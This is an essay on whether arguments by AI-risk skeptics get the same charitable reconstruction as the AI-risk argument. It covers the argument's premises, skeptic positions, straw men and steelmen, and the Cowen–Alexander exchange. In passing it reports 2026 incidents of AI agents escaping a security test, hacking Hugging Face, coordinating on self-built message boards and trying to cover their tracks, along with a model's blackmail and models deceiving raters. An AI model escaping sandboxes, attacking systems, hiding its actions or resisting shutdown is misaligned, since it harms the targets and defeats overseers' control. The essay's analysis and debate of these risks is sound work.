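# Whether AI Risk Skeptics' Arguments Get the Same Charitable Reconstruction as Arguments for AI Risk

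## The AI risk argument and the people who reject it

Some founders of computing, including Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, worried that people might build machines they could not control. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the worry to a wide audience. People who share it argue that AI more capable than humans may pursue goals its makers did not intend and take control from humanity. This report calls that the risk argument. Versions of its conclusion range from a permanent loss of human influence over the future to extinction. A skeptic is anyone who rejects the argument or thinks its conclusion is very unlikely.

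Experts disagree about how seriously to take the argument for AI risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that some specialists think human extinction is plausible and others think it is implausible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, gives estimates of the chance of catastrophe that range from 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI. Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research worried least. They may worry less because they don't know the research, but the cause could also run the other way, since a researcher who finds the idea silly has little reason to study it.

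### The argument in five premises

One of the most careful statements of the case comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which lays it out in six premises. In plainer words, and with a premise about speed that Carlsmith does not rely on but many others do, the argument goes like this:

1. People will build AI systems that outdo the best humans at work that brings power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans of their own.
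2. Some of these systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend.
3. Power over people and resources will help with almost any such goal, so the systems will seek it.
4. People will fail to contain, correct or switch off the systems.
5. All this will happen too quickly for institutions to learn from smaller failures first.

If all five hold, humanity loses control of its future for good.

The first premise is usually stated in terms of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Carlsmith requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, be able to plan, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what power would bring. One proposed route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the research that produces their successors, so that each generation speeds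 up the next. Carlsmith puts little weight on this and does not treat a sudden leap in ability as essential. A critic who shows that such a leap is unlikely has therefore answered some versions of the argument, but not Carlsmith's.

The second premise concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train modern AI models rather than writing goals into them directly, and they cannot fully predict what behavior the training will produce. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. Sometimes the training target is a poor stand-in for what the developer wanted. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at getting them right. In other cases the system learns the wrong thing from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect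 a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. Talk of an AI's "goals" need not imply that it feels or wants anything. Bengio and colleagues define the abilities that matter for loss of control purely by a system's outputs and their effects, and take no position on whether AI is conscious.

An agent that walks to the wrong corner of a video game is harmless. On this argument, a misplaced goal becomes dangerous because of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals all give a reason to seek resources, influence and continued operation. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell insurance would both do better with more computers, more money and nobody able to turn them off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but is not *trying* to spread. A capable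 system with a reason to hold on to power would work against efforts to contain it.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. The result was roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 when the work came out in 2021, and Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. A critic who puts any one premise near zero can grant all the others and still get a result near zero. Two skeptics may therefore reach the same conclusion while disagreeing about almost all the premises.

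### Which premise skeptics deny

Journalists often treat skepticism about AI as a single attitude. In late 2024 the technology writer Casey Newton divided the critics into two camps, one that thinks AI is real and dangerous and one that thinks it is fake and "sucks". Benjamin Riley, a self-described skeptic who writes about AI and education, replied with *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, which lists about nine groups, including cognitive scientists, novelists and schoolteachers. Riley asks whether the members of eight of these groups think AI is fake or that it sucks, and answers no for seven and "kind of" for one, a group of commentators Riley labels neo-Luddites. When Riley pressed Newton to name skeptics other than the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Newton named only people from that group.

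Riley's list also shows how little "AI skeptic" overlaps with "skeptic of the risk argument". Only one of the nine groups is defined by doubts about doom. LeCun appears in a footnote, as adjacent to the movement, and the psychologist Steven Pinker and the economist Tyler Cowen do not appear at all. It therefore makes more sense to sort skeptics of the risk argument by the premise they deny.

**That such AI is coming.** Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing until it passes the human level. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's view that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. A milder doubt is much more common among scientists. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute belongs to a group whose members,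 by Riley's account, mostly don't expect human-level AI to come from simply enlarging language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Many of them think other methods could produce it. They disagree about the method and perhaps the date, but they don't dispute the premise that such AI is coming.

LeCun doubts that AI would have harmful goals. He expects machines to become very capable but sees no reason why intelligence would make them want to dominate. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) shows that the events of last summer did not change his mind.

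**The claim that AI could escape control and defeat humanity.** In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually. He doubts that machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon, and adds that nobody has convincingly described how even a hostile superintelligence could kill every human. It is fair to ask people who predict extinction for such a description. The objection has less force against Carlsmith, whose conclusion requires only that humans permanently lose power, which could happen without extinction.

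**The next premise is that AI's effects would be fast.** The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree. Their view, known as the normal technology thesis, is that AI's effects, like those of electricity, depend on slow deployment that people can steer. They also think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, so they deny part of the previous premise too.

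Cowen doubts that anyone can foresee where a change as large as AI will lead. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because, they say, the exercise makes sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. Carlsmith has some sympathy with doubts about long-range forecasting, but replies that people who care about the future and can affect it are betting on it anyway, whether or not they make explicit forecasts.

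Narayanan and Kapoor do not call themselves AI skeptics. In their guide, they warn readers not to be misled on this point by the title of their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and say that only inside the Silicon Valley bubble could their position be seen as skeptical. *AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word does not mean minor. The two are skeptical of the risk argument but of very little else about AI. Both also contributed to the report by Bengio and colleagues, Kapoor in its writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser, so the two sides of the debate are not entirely separate.

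A last set of critics objects to the conversation about AI risk rather than to any particular premise. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complains that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else, and cites the linguist Emily Bender on how news outlets decide who counts as an expert. Strictly, none of this bears on whether the premises are true, since an argument can be useful to rich companies and also correct. But Ball's point matters to anyone who believes in the risk mainly because people inside the laboratories say so, and their testimony was a good part of the public case in the autumn of 2026.

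### Why the quarrel sharpened in 2026

AI changed a great deal during the year. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, reliably completed some programming jobs of about half an hour and failed on longer ones. They judged that agents could not yet work autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. By December, agents often finished software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they could work in large teams. As Alexander points out to Pinker, an internal OpenAI model has also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous, previously unsolved question about the equations of fluid flow. Methods for aligning and monitoring AI systems remain imperfect.

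In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken out of a security test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). Outside investigators later found that some 1,200 agents had used message boards they had built to coordinate the attack and their attempts to cover it up, according to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own agents.

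People interpreted these events through the premises they already held. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) saw mainly a security failure, and noted that the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from doing serious harm. They also conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) rejected the word "rogue" because it draws investigators' attention to a model's behavior and away from the decisions of the managers who ran it.

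On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed in a reply quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. These statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe and of how far the technical work has progressed. They are weaker evidence that the risk is really that high, because the estimate is one person's judgment and Hubinger's reply did not explain the reasoning behind it.

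Within a week Futrelle wrote that time had run out for "AI risk deniers". The label implies that the question is closed, so a reader who accepts it has little reason to find out what the critics argue. The critics could be just as dismissive, as when Marcus wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". In an October letter, Alexander answered four of Pinker's arguments one by one and also called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable. In late November, Pinker (2026) continued the argument in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

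A point-by-point answer can still miss the opponent's view. Alexander had earlier written a long response to Narayanan and Kapoor. They accepted it as a good-faith effort, but said in their guide that he mostly talked past them and picked out the wrong points of disagreement. They wrote that if you take one statement, drop the premises and definitions that led up to it, and read it through your own worldview, "it will seem like your opponent is clueless". They may be right about that exchange, or they may be making excuses. The same doubt applies to every skeptic named so far. A critic's argument may look weak because it is weak or because nobody has stated it well.

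## Restating, strengthening and replacing an opponent's argument

Anyone who restates an argument changes it a little, and some changes are fairer than others. A straw man is a weaker version of an argument than the one its author gave, attacked in its place. Reporting Marcus's objection to predictions of human extinction as "Marcus thinks AI will never be powerful" would create a straw man, because Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually.

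A faithful reconstruction makes the author's own premises explicit, in a form the author would accept. Reconstructed this way, Marcus's argument might be that people who predict extinction must explain how it would happen, that they have not done so convincingly, and that there is therefore little reason to believe them. As an objection to Carlsmith, this has a gap, because his conclusion requires only that humans permanently lose power. A friendly reader could fill the gap by adding that whatever makes it hard to kill everyone also makes it hard to rule everyone permanently. This is a repair, which adds or replaces a premise to make the argument stronger. The new premise may well be false, since conquerors have often ruled people they could not have exterminated, but the argument now at least applies to Carlsmith's conclusion. A steelman is the strongest version of an argument that the person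 restating it can build, and it usually includes some repair. Charitable reconstruction is the general term for restating an argument in a good form, with or without repair.

Straw men come in several kinds, some of which involve no misquotation. The philosophers Aikin and Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, start with plain distortion, as when one person proposes amending a system of job interviews and a critic replies that abolishing it would be a mistake. In a "weak man", the critic quotes accurately but picks the weakest of several arguments and treats its defeat as the defeat of them all. In a "hollow man", the critic invents a silly position and assigns it to a vague group, often with the words "some say". Casey Newton's camp of critics who think AI is fake comes close to this, since hardly any of the skeptics on Riley's list belong in it. Aikin and Casey think exaggeration is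 sometimes acceptable, as when a music teacher tells a student that the playing sounds like a tortured cat. They call it a fallacy when the speaker uses it to end a discussion too early or to make the opponent look incompetent.

### Charity as a condition of understanding

The American philosopher Donald Davidson used "charity" in a stricter sense than the everyday one, which is something like generosity toward an opponent. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. She cannot tell what his sentences mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that she starts by assuming that he is mostly consistent and that his simplest beliefs mostly match the things around him that cause them. If he makes the same sounds whenever a rabbit runs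 past, she guesses that they are about rabbits and tests the guess against what he says later. Any particular guess may be wrong, but she cannot give up the general assumption, because without it she would have nothing to interpret.

Davidson's principle therefore has little to do with kindness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, an interpreter should attribute a false belief to a speaker when what she knows about him makes that the more reasonable reading. The principle gives readers good reason to suspect they have misunderstood when a well-informed person seems to have written something absurd. They still may not find a good argument, since someone whose beliefs are mostly true can reason badly about one subject. The principle supports reconstructing an argument faithfully but doesn't justify adding premises to it.

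### Is steelmanning normal or niche?

In a 2011 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check whether someone understands an opposing view. In his ideological Turing test, modeled on Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human, a person tries to pass for someone on the other side. In the design quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests*, Caplan, a libertarian, joins five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers question them for an hour and then vote on who isn't really a liberal. The liberal economist Paul Krugman would face the same test among libertarians. Caplan thought success was a real sign of objectivity, though he admitted that the test suits highly idiosyncratic views less well. That is a serious limit here because few people share a view like Cowen's on AI and could sit on the jury, so the nearest substitute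 is to ask Cowen himself.

Rob Bensinger and Zack Davis disagree about how this test compares with steelmanning. Both write on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the risk argument. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that what a person believes is a factual question, and that a reader who looks for a similar but better argument has stopped trying to answer it. He thinks people should instead learn about the subject, try to describe each other's reasoning correctly, and look for cruxes, the beliefs that, if changed, would change someone's conclusion. He would keep steelmen for brainstorming but drop the word "charity", because people use it to mean both friendliness and accuracy.

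Bensinger quotes two people who dislike having their arguments steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, finds it unsatisfying to discuss steelmen of his arguments because they rarely resemble his views. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in AI doom, says that people who steelman usually think they are talking to somebody hapless. Karnofsky also takes AI risk seriously, so this complaint doesn't come only from skeptics.

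Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, reverses the ranking. He is usually more interested in the world than in other people's beliefs about it. He could not pass for a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception and doesn't think this matters much. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass for him first, because that would make it harder for them to point out his mistakes. If a criticism is faulty but a corrected version would expose a real weakness, he wants to find that version. He compares this to programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own.

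The comparison also shows where Davis's case is weakest. Someone who changes an opponent's argument can't test the result the way a programmer can test changed code, and may replace a premise that looked odd but that the argument depended on. Davis concedes that people who think they are steelmanning sometimes build worse arguments than the originals, and that the ideological Turing test is then a crucial remedy. He considers such cases a sign of an unhealthy discussion. But people who make this mistake don't know they are making it, and it is most likely between groups with very different assumptions, like the two sides of the AI debate.

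Bensinger is right that nobody can judge whether skeptics have had a fair hearing without knowing what they think. If the aim is to judge the risk itself, Davis is right that it hardly matters who thought of an argument, and a good objection still counts if the person who first raised it put it badly. One commenter under Davis's post suggested steelmanning positions rather than people, which is consistent with both points. It still makes sense to restate the argument faithfully first, because otherwise there is nothing to compare the improved version with.

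### When an argument gets too much help

Repairing an argument can give its author credit for a case somebody else made. Aikin and Casey call this an "iron man". Their main example is a television interview broadcast in January 2012. The journalist Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's refusal to raise taxes fit with the record of Ronald Reagan, who had raised them. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever done so, and his spokesman interrupted to say that Stahl had her facts wrong.

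A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that the top tax rate fell from 70 to 28 percent under Reagan, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The claim that taxes fell overall is much easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it. Because the blogger passed it off as Cantor's view, Stahl seemed to have attacked a straw man.

Aikin and Casey object to improving other people's arguments only in some cases. They think people learn most from a strong opponent and may have to construct one if none turns up. In their example from a philosophy class, a student says it is impossible to know what you would want if you knew nothing about yourself. The professor turns this into a respectable objection to John Rawls's theory of justice, and the student learns how to do better next time. Aikin and Casey consider it a fallacy to improve an argument when the improved version is still unlikely to succeed,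 or when doing so takes time from more important questions, encourages the speaker to produce more bad arguments, or misrepresents earlier critics. In a later version of the work, *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), they present these cases as limits on the virtue of open-mindedness.

The harm to earlier critics matters a good deal in the AI debate. Someone who repairs a skeptic's argument and then scolds people for answering the original treats those people the way the blogger treated Stahl. The rule against encouraging bad arguments is harder to apply fairly, because each side thinks the other makes them. Whether both sides deserve the same patience is a separate question.

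### Motives in place of arguments

A critic can also ignore the argument and explain why the opponent makes it. Skeptics do this when they attribute warnings about AI to the profit motive. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three versions of this claim, in which companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to persuade governments to shut out smaller competitors. He introduces the first with "some say" and doesn't name anyone. This would be a hollow man if nobody held the view, but people do hold views like these. Lennard's article, for example, comes close to the complaint about distraction.

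Alexander answers the theory about profit with evidence about who believes in the risk. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that the warnings did not begin as a sales pitch. It is much weaker evidence about whether they are correct, which the theory about profit didn't address either.

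Alexander treats LeCun similarly in the same post. He describes how Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, came to warn about AI. Then he adds in brackets that LeCun "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". Readers will infer that money explains LeCun's opinion, and the aside gives none of his reasons. Motives matter when a speaker relies on authority, because a financial stake makes testimony less independent, but they don't help in deciding whether a premise is true.

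### Cowen and Alexander, March 2023

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, posted on his blog Marginal Revolution on March 27, 2023, Cowen says that almost all living Americans have known only American dominance and a lack of radical technological change. He thinks AI is about to end the technological calm and that American dominance is under strain too. He argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea what would follow. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also distrusts long chains of argument about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than how a changed world would hold together, so people who keep arguing become more pessimistic.

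Cowen then raises an obvious objection himself, asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He replies that the old stability is ending anyway, so staying on the ground isn't an option, and asks instead whether people will get something in return for the upheaval. He says AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and extend America's lead, whereas waiting might produce a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. He sees no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

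Alexander replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which reduces Cowen's argument to two lines: we have no idea what will happen, therefore it'll be fine. He quotes Cowen on the printing press, adds his own "Therefore, it'll be fine", and then quotes Cowen on the illusion of predictability. He skips the paragraphs about the plane, the end of stability and China. He says he would normally try to steelman Cowen, but is "having trouble figuring out what the strong version is", and offers three guesses.

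- **Few things have ever threatened to kill humanity, so the risk is low until someone gives a strong argument that it isn't.** Alexander asks the reader to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody has a record of past starships from which to work out the odds. For AI, one person can say that a hundred major inventions have left humanity alive, and another can say that more intelligent human species have repeatedly wiped out their predecessors. Somebody has to argue for one comparison over the other.
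- **There are a hundred possible outcomes and extinction is only one, so its chance is 1 percent.** The aliens might be traders, missionaries or dead. But the outcomes on such a list are not equally likely, and anyone could shrink the danger by making the list longer.
- **Nobody has proved the danger, so we should treat it as zero.** Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question.

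The replies are good, since a long list of futures does not make each one improbable. The guess about a hundred outcomes also has some basis in what Cowen wrote, because he called extinction a distant possibility "just like every other future". But Alexander's alternative has a similar problem. He says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 percent. Someone who knows nothing about an object's color should then give 50 percent each to red, blue and green, which adds up to 150 percent. Alexander could answer that knowing the colors exclude each other is already information. The probabilities would then depend heavily on how one divides up the possibilities, however, which was his own objection to the list of a hundred.

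Cowen replied in *Thursday assorted links*. He called himself a big fan of Alexander's but described the post as "a gross misrepresentation of what I wrote", and listed what he said it had missed. His list mentions "Knightian" uncertainty, a term named after the economist Frank Knight for situations where nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, unlike the roll of a die. Some of his complaints hold up better than others when checked against the two texts.

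| What Cowen says Alexander missed | Cowen's original essay | Alexander's post |
|---|---|---|
| AI is coming anyway | A central step | Only a closing joke about America's talent for blocking innovation |
| China | Yes | Absent |
| Reasoning from history | Yes | Quoted, but discussed only as a question of base rates |
| Hayek and Knightian uncertainty | Hayek in passing, Knight not by name | Quotes the remark about Hayek without discussing it |
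| Long arguments make people too pessimistic | Yes | Quoted but not answered |
| Safety work has to wait for more progress | Absent | Absent |

Alexander can hardly have misrepresented the point about safety work, because Cowen had not yet made it. Cowen is right on the main point. The starship example repeats the plane example, which Cowen had already answered. A critic may think the answer is bad, but leaving it out turns a comparison between two dangerous courses into a claim that nothing bad will happen. Cowen had even written that the amount of bad disruption would be high. When The Free Press reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, its editor summed up the argument as the claim that this technology "cannot and will not be stopped". She admired the essay and so is not neutral, but her summary shows that an ordinary reader could find the step that Alexander left out.

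Both men also speculated about motives. Cowen called almost all responses to AI, from the optimists' to Yudkowsky's, "copes". Alexander wondered whether Cowen avoided giving a probability in order to "launder his bad argument".

### Cowen's argument, restated and repaired

A faithful reconstruction needs the paragraphs that Alexander skipped:

1. Nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology, so detailed arguments for doom deserve little weight.
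2. The old stability is ending whatever Americans decide about AI.
3. If America holds back, others will go ahead, and no international agreement will stop them.
4. Going ahead brings large benefits and keeps America in the lead.
5. So America should go ahead, while people work on alignment.

Each line is based on a passage in the essay. Cowen would probably accept the content but perhaps not the numbering, since he told Alexander that plenty of arguments don't fit the categories of LessWrong posts.

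Alexander's rebuttal is much weaker against this version. Going ahead is roughly the better choice when (*p* − *q*) × *L* is smaller than *G*, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe if America goes ahead, *q* is the chance if it slows down, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *G* is the extra benefit of going ahead. Alexander presses Cowen to say what *p* is, but the conclusion depends on the difference between *p* and *q*. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. If slowing down would leave it there, even a small benefit is a reason to go ahead, but if slowing down would reduce it to 30 percent, the benefits have to outweigh a three-point difference in the chance that everyone dies.

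So Cowen needs the difference to be very small, and agnosticism can't establish that. A believer in Knightian uncertainty may refuse to assign values to *p* and *q*, but still has to judge that slowing down would not make the world much safer, which is a forecast. Cowen's expectation that the good will considerably outweigh the bad is also a forecast. He does allow that people can predict the short term, imperfectly, and the race with China may count as short term, but the net effect of AI on civilization does not.

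Cowen's premise that nobody can slow AI down also looks less secure than it did in 2023, when he pointed out that chatbots were popular and useful and that few people in Washington were worried. Alexander reports that by October 2026, AI companies themselves were suggesting that they coordinate to slow progress. Rivals may still refuse, but anyone who argues from "this is all happening anyway" has to consider how fast it happens as well as whether it does.

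The argument is stronger with the added premise that AI's harms will be small enough at each step for people to notice and correct them before they become permanent. The essay does not contain this premise, though Cowen's remark that safety has to wait for more progress comes close, since waiting makes sense only if problems leave time to fix them. With it, the historical examples support the argument better, because people learned to live with fire by watching some houses burn and building the next ones differently. Uncertainty then becomes a reason for trial and error, which doesn't require anyone to predict the outcome. Alexander's starship analogy also stops applying, because the starship arrives all at once, while people would get years of practice with weaker AI systems before they face stronger ones.

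The repaired argument contradicts the risk argument's premise about speed. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the repair to some extent, because it did limited harm and people could study it afterwards. But more capable agents might succeed in hiding what they did. To defeat this version, Alexander would have to show that people learn too little about strong systems from the failures of weak ones. Cowen would have to give up some of his agnosticism to defend it, since the added premise is a prediction about the course of a radical technology, and he might well refuse to do so.

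Cowen himself added different arguments in May 2023, in the podcast episode he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). He argued that the worriers needed to make a more convincing case, and that they were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain danger. His demand for a better case resembles Alexander's guess that Cowen considered the risk low until someone gave a strong argument otherwise. Alexander had misdescribed the essay, but he may have been closer to part of Cowen's thinking than Cowen acknowledged.

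### How to classify a restatement

Three questions are enough to sort most cases.

1. **Would the author sign it?** The best evidence is the author's own reply, or a joint statement like the one that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with some of their opponents. Authors sometimes reject a fair summary because it makes them look bad, so it is worth checking each line against the text as well. If the author would refuse, and the original is stronger, the restatement is a straw man.
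2. **Which premise is new?** If there is none, and nothing important is missing, the reconstruction is faithful. If there is one, and the argument is stronger for it, the restatement is a repair, and the restater should say who added the premise. Someone who passes it off as the author's own has built an iron man.
3. **Does the rebuttal still work against the stronger version?** If it does, the critic has answered the position as well as the person. If it doesn't, the critic may have won the exchange and still have no answer to the best argument on the other side. Alexander's starship works against "we have no idea, therefore it'll be fine". It leaves Cowen's comparison of the alternatives almost untouched.

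## How much work has gone into restating each side's case

Since 2014, people who take the risk argument seriously have rebuilt it several times, often replacing a premise that critics had attacked. Few writers have tried to make any of the skeptics' arguments as strong as possible, and opponents have mostly listed them with a rebuttal beside each one. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone was unfair, since skeptics could have strengthened the arguments themselves.

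### How the risk argument changed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* focused mainly on a case in which a single AI system improves itself very quickly, gains a decisive lead over everyone else and reshapes the world around a badly chosen goal. Carlsmith's version does not depend on such a sudden advance. In 2022 Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann revised the premise about goals in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, so that nobody has to choose a bad one. In their version, a system trained on human feedback may learn to deceive the people who score it, because deception sometimes earns higher scores, and it may learn goals in training that it then pursues in new situations.

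*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts in 2022 and found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by others in their field to more philosophical writing.

The newest version of the argument, in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is bolder than Carlsmith's and easier to attack. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI's preferences will match ours. As Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) summarize the book's thesis in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, AI trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and once it is more powerful than humans it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. On this view, engineers get only one try,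 because they can test their ideas only on systems too weak to overpower humans.

Repeated repairs can make an argument impossible to test. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of this, writing that the two failed to predict language models, or how easily companies would make them behave in a friendly way, and then maintained that their theory had fitted the facts all along. The charge has less force against Ngo and his coauthors, because researchers can check their claims about deception in training against existing models.

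### "No standard argument to respond to"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They want to answer these critics but complain that "there is no standard argument to respond to". They treat the 2025 book as the closest thing to a canonical text, but criticize it for not stating its premises clearly. Its main chapter on misaligned goals, they say, contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company, and almost no research.

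These are fair criticisms of the book. But Carlsmith had published numbered premises four years earlier, which a critic who wants clear premises could have used. Choosing the book makes sense if the aim is to answer Yudkowsky, whom Barnett and colleagues call the community's central figure, but it leaves the clearer versions of the argument unanswered.

The essay also shows that skeptics don't always strengthen the arguments they attack. Yudkowsky and Soares cite several cases of bad behavior as evidence that AI has "alien drives", including blackmail by one of Anthropic's models and antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human failings, so the cases suggest human drives. A reader commented that the word "alien" was a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. The reader wished Barnett and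 colleagues had tried to strengthen the argument before refuting it. Their reply is much weaker if "alien" is taken to mean "different from ours".

Their other main reply still works after this change. They argue that AI will pass through many stages between powerless and unstoppable, and that people will find and fix problems along the way. They compare the middle stages to Microsoft today, which is hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. As evidence, they point out that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and correcting what went wrong. Cowen's argument needed this premise but lacked it, and here three skeptics supplied it themselves.

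### Objections collected by people who work on AI risk

Some of the most careful writing against the argument for AI risk comes from people who study AI risk for a living. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) condenses the argument into three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, achieving those goals would probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and systems with such goals will probably take control of the future. She then looks for gaps in each claim.

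One gap is that "goal-directed" can mean several things. A perfect maximizer, which always does whatever best serves its goal, has a reason to control anything that might help. A thermostat is goal-directed only in a very weak sense. Grace describes machines in between, which could tidy a house or run a social media account by using a huge set of fixed responses, without looking for a strange new route to their goal. Buyers might prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

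Another gap concerns how bad a slightly wrong goal would be. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so an AI that had all of them except boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace compares this to a child who forgets the nose when drawing a face from memory, a mistake that AI systems trained on photographs almost never make. She expects a system that learns values from many examples to make only small errors, and people's values already differ slightly from one another's. She grants that this argument fails if the system only pretends to share its trainers' values, because its real goals could then be almost anything.

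Grace also sketches how the world would look if each gap mattered, so readers can check the sketches against later events. In one, customers mostly want systems like the GPT and DALL-E of 2022, which turn an input into an output without pursuing goals. Companies now build and sell agents in large numbers, so that has not happened. Another sketch, in which AI systems usually care about what people trained them to care about, is harder to check because a system that hid its goals would look the same.

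Grace calls the post "a bunch of arguments that occur to me" and warns that other writers may already have filled the gaps. It is not a charitable reconstruction of any skeptic's argument. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) went through the post point by point and argued that existing work already answers her objections or that they disappear under a slightly different version of the risk argument. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* is by someone who accepts all three claims and checked each objection for a reason to change their mind. Grace's objections prompted people to improve the risk argument, but nobody seems to have done as much to improve the objections.

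AI Impacts later published risk arguments with selected counterarguments underneath. One argument is that AI might help some people create a future that most others would consider catastrophic. A counterargument is that this is true of anything that gives people power, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. The entry lists people who have discussed the risk argument favorably, including Carlsmith and Alexander, but it lists nobody for the counterarguments, so readers can't look up who has defended them.

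*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, by a self-described non-expert, sorts skeptical positions into groups with invented names such as "Fizzlers" and "Why-skeptics". Each position has to refute the risk argument on its own while granting the rest of the argument. The list is tidy but poorly suited to critics like Narayanan and Kapoor, who question several premises at once and whose doubts support each other.

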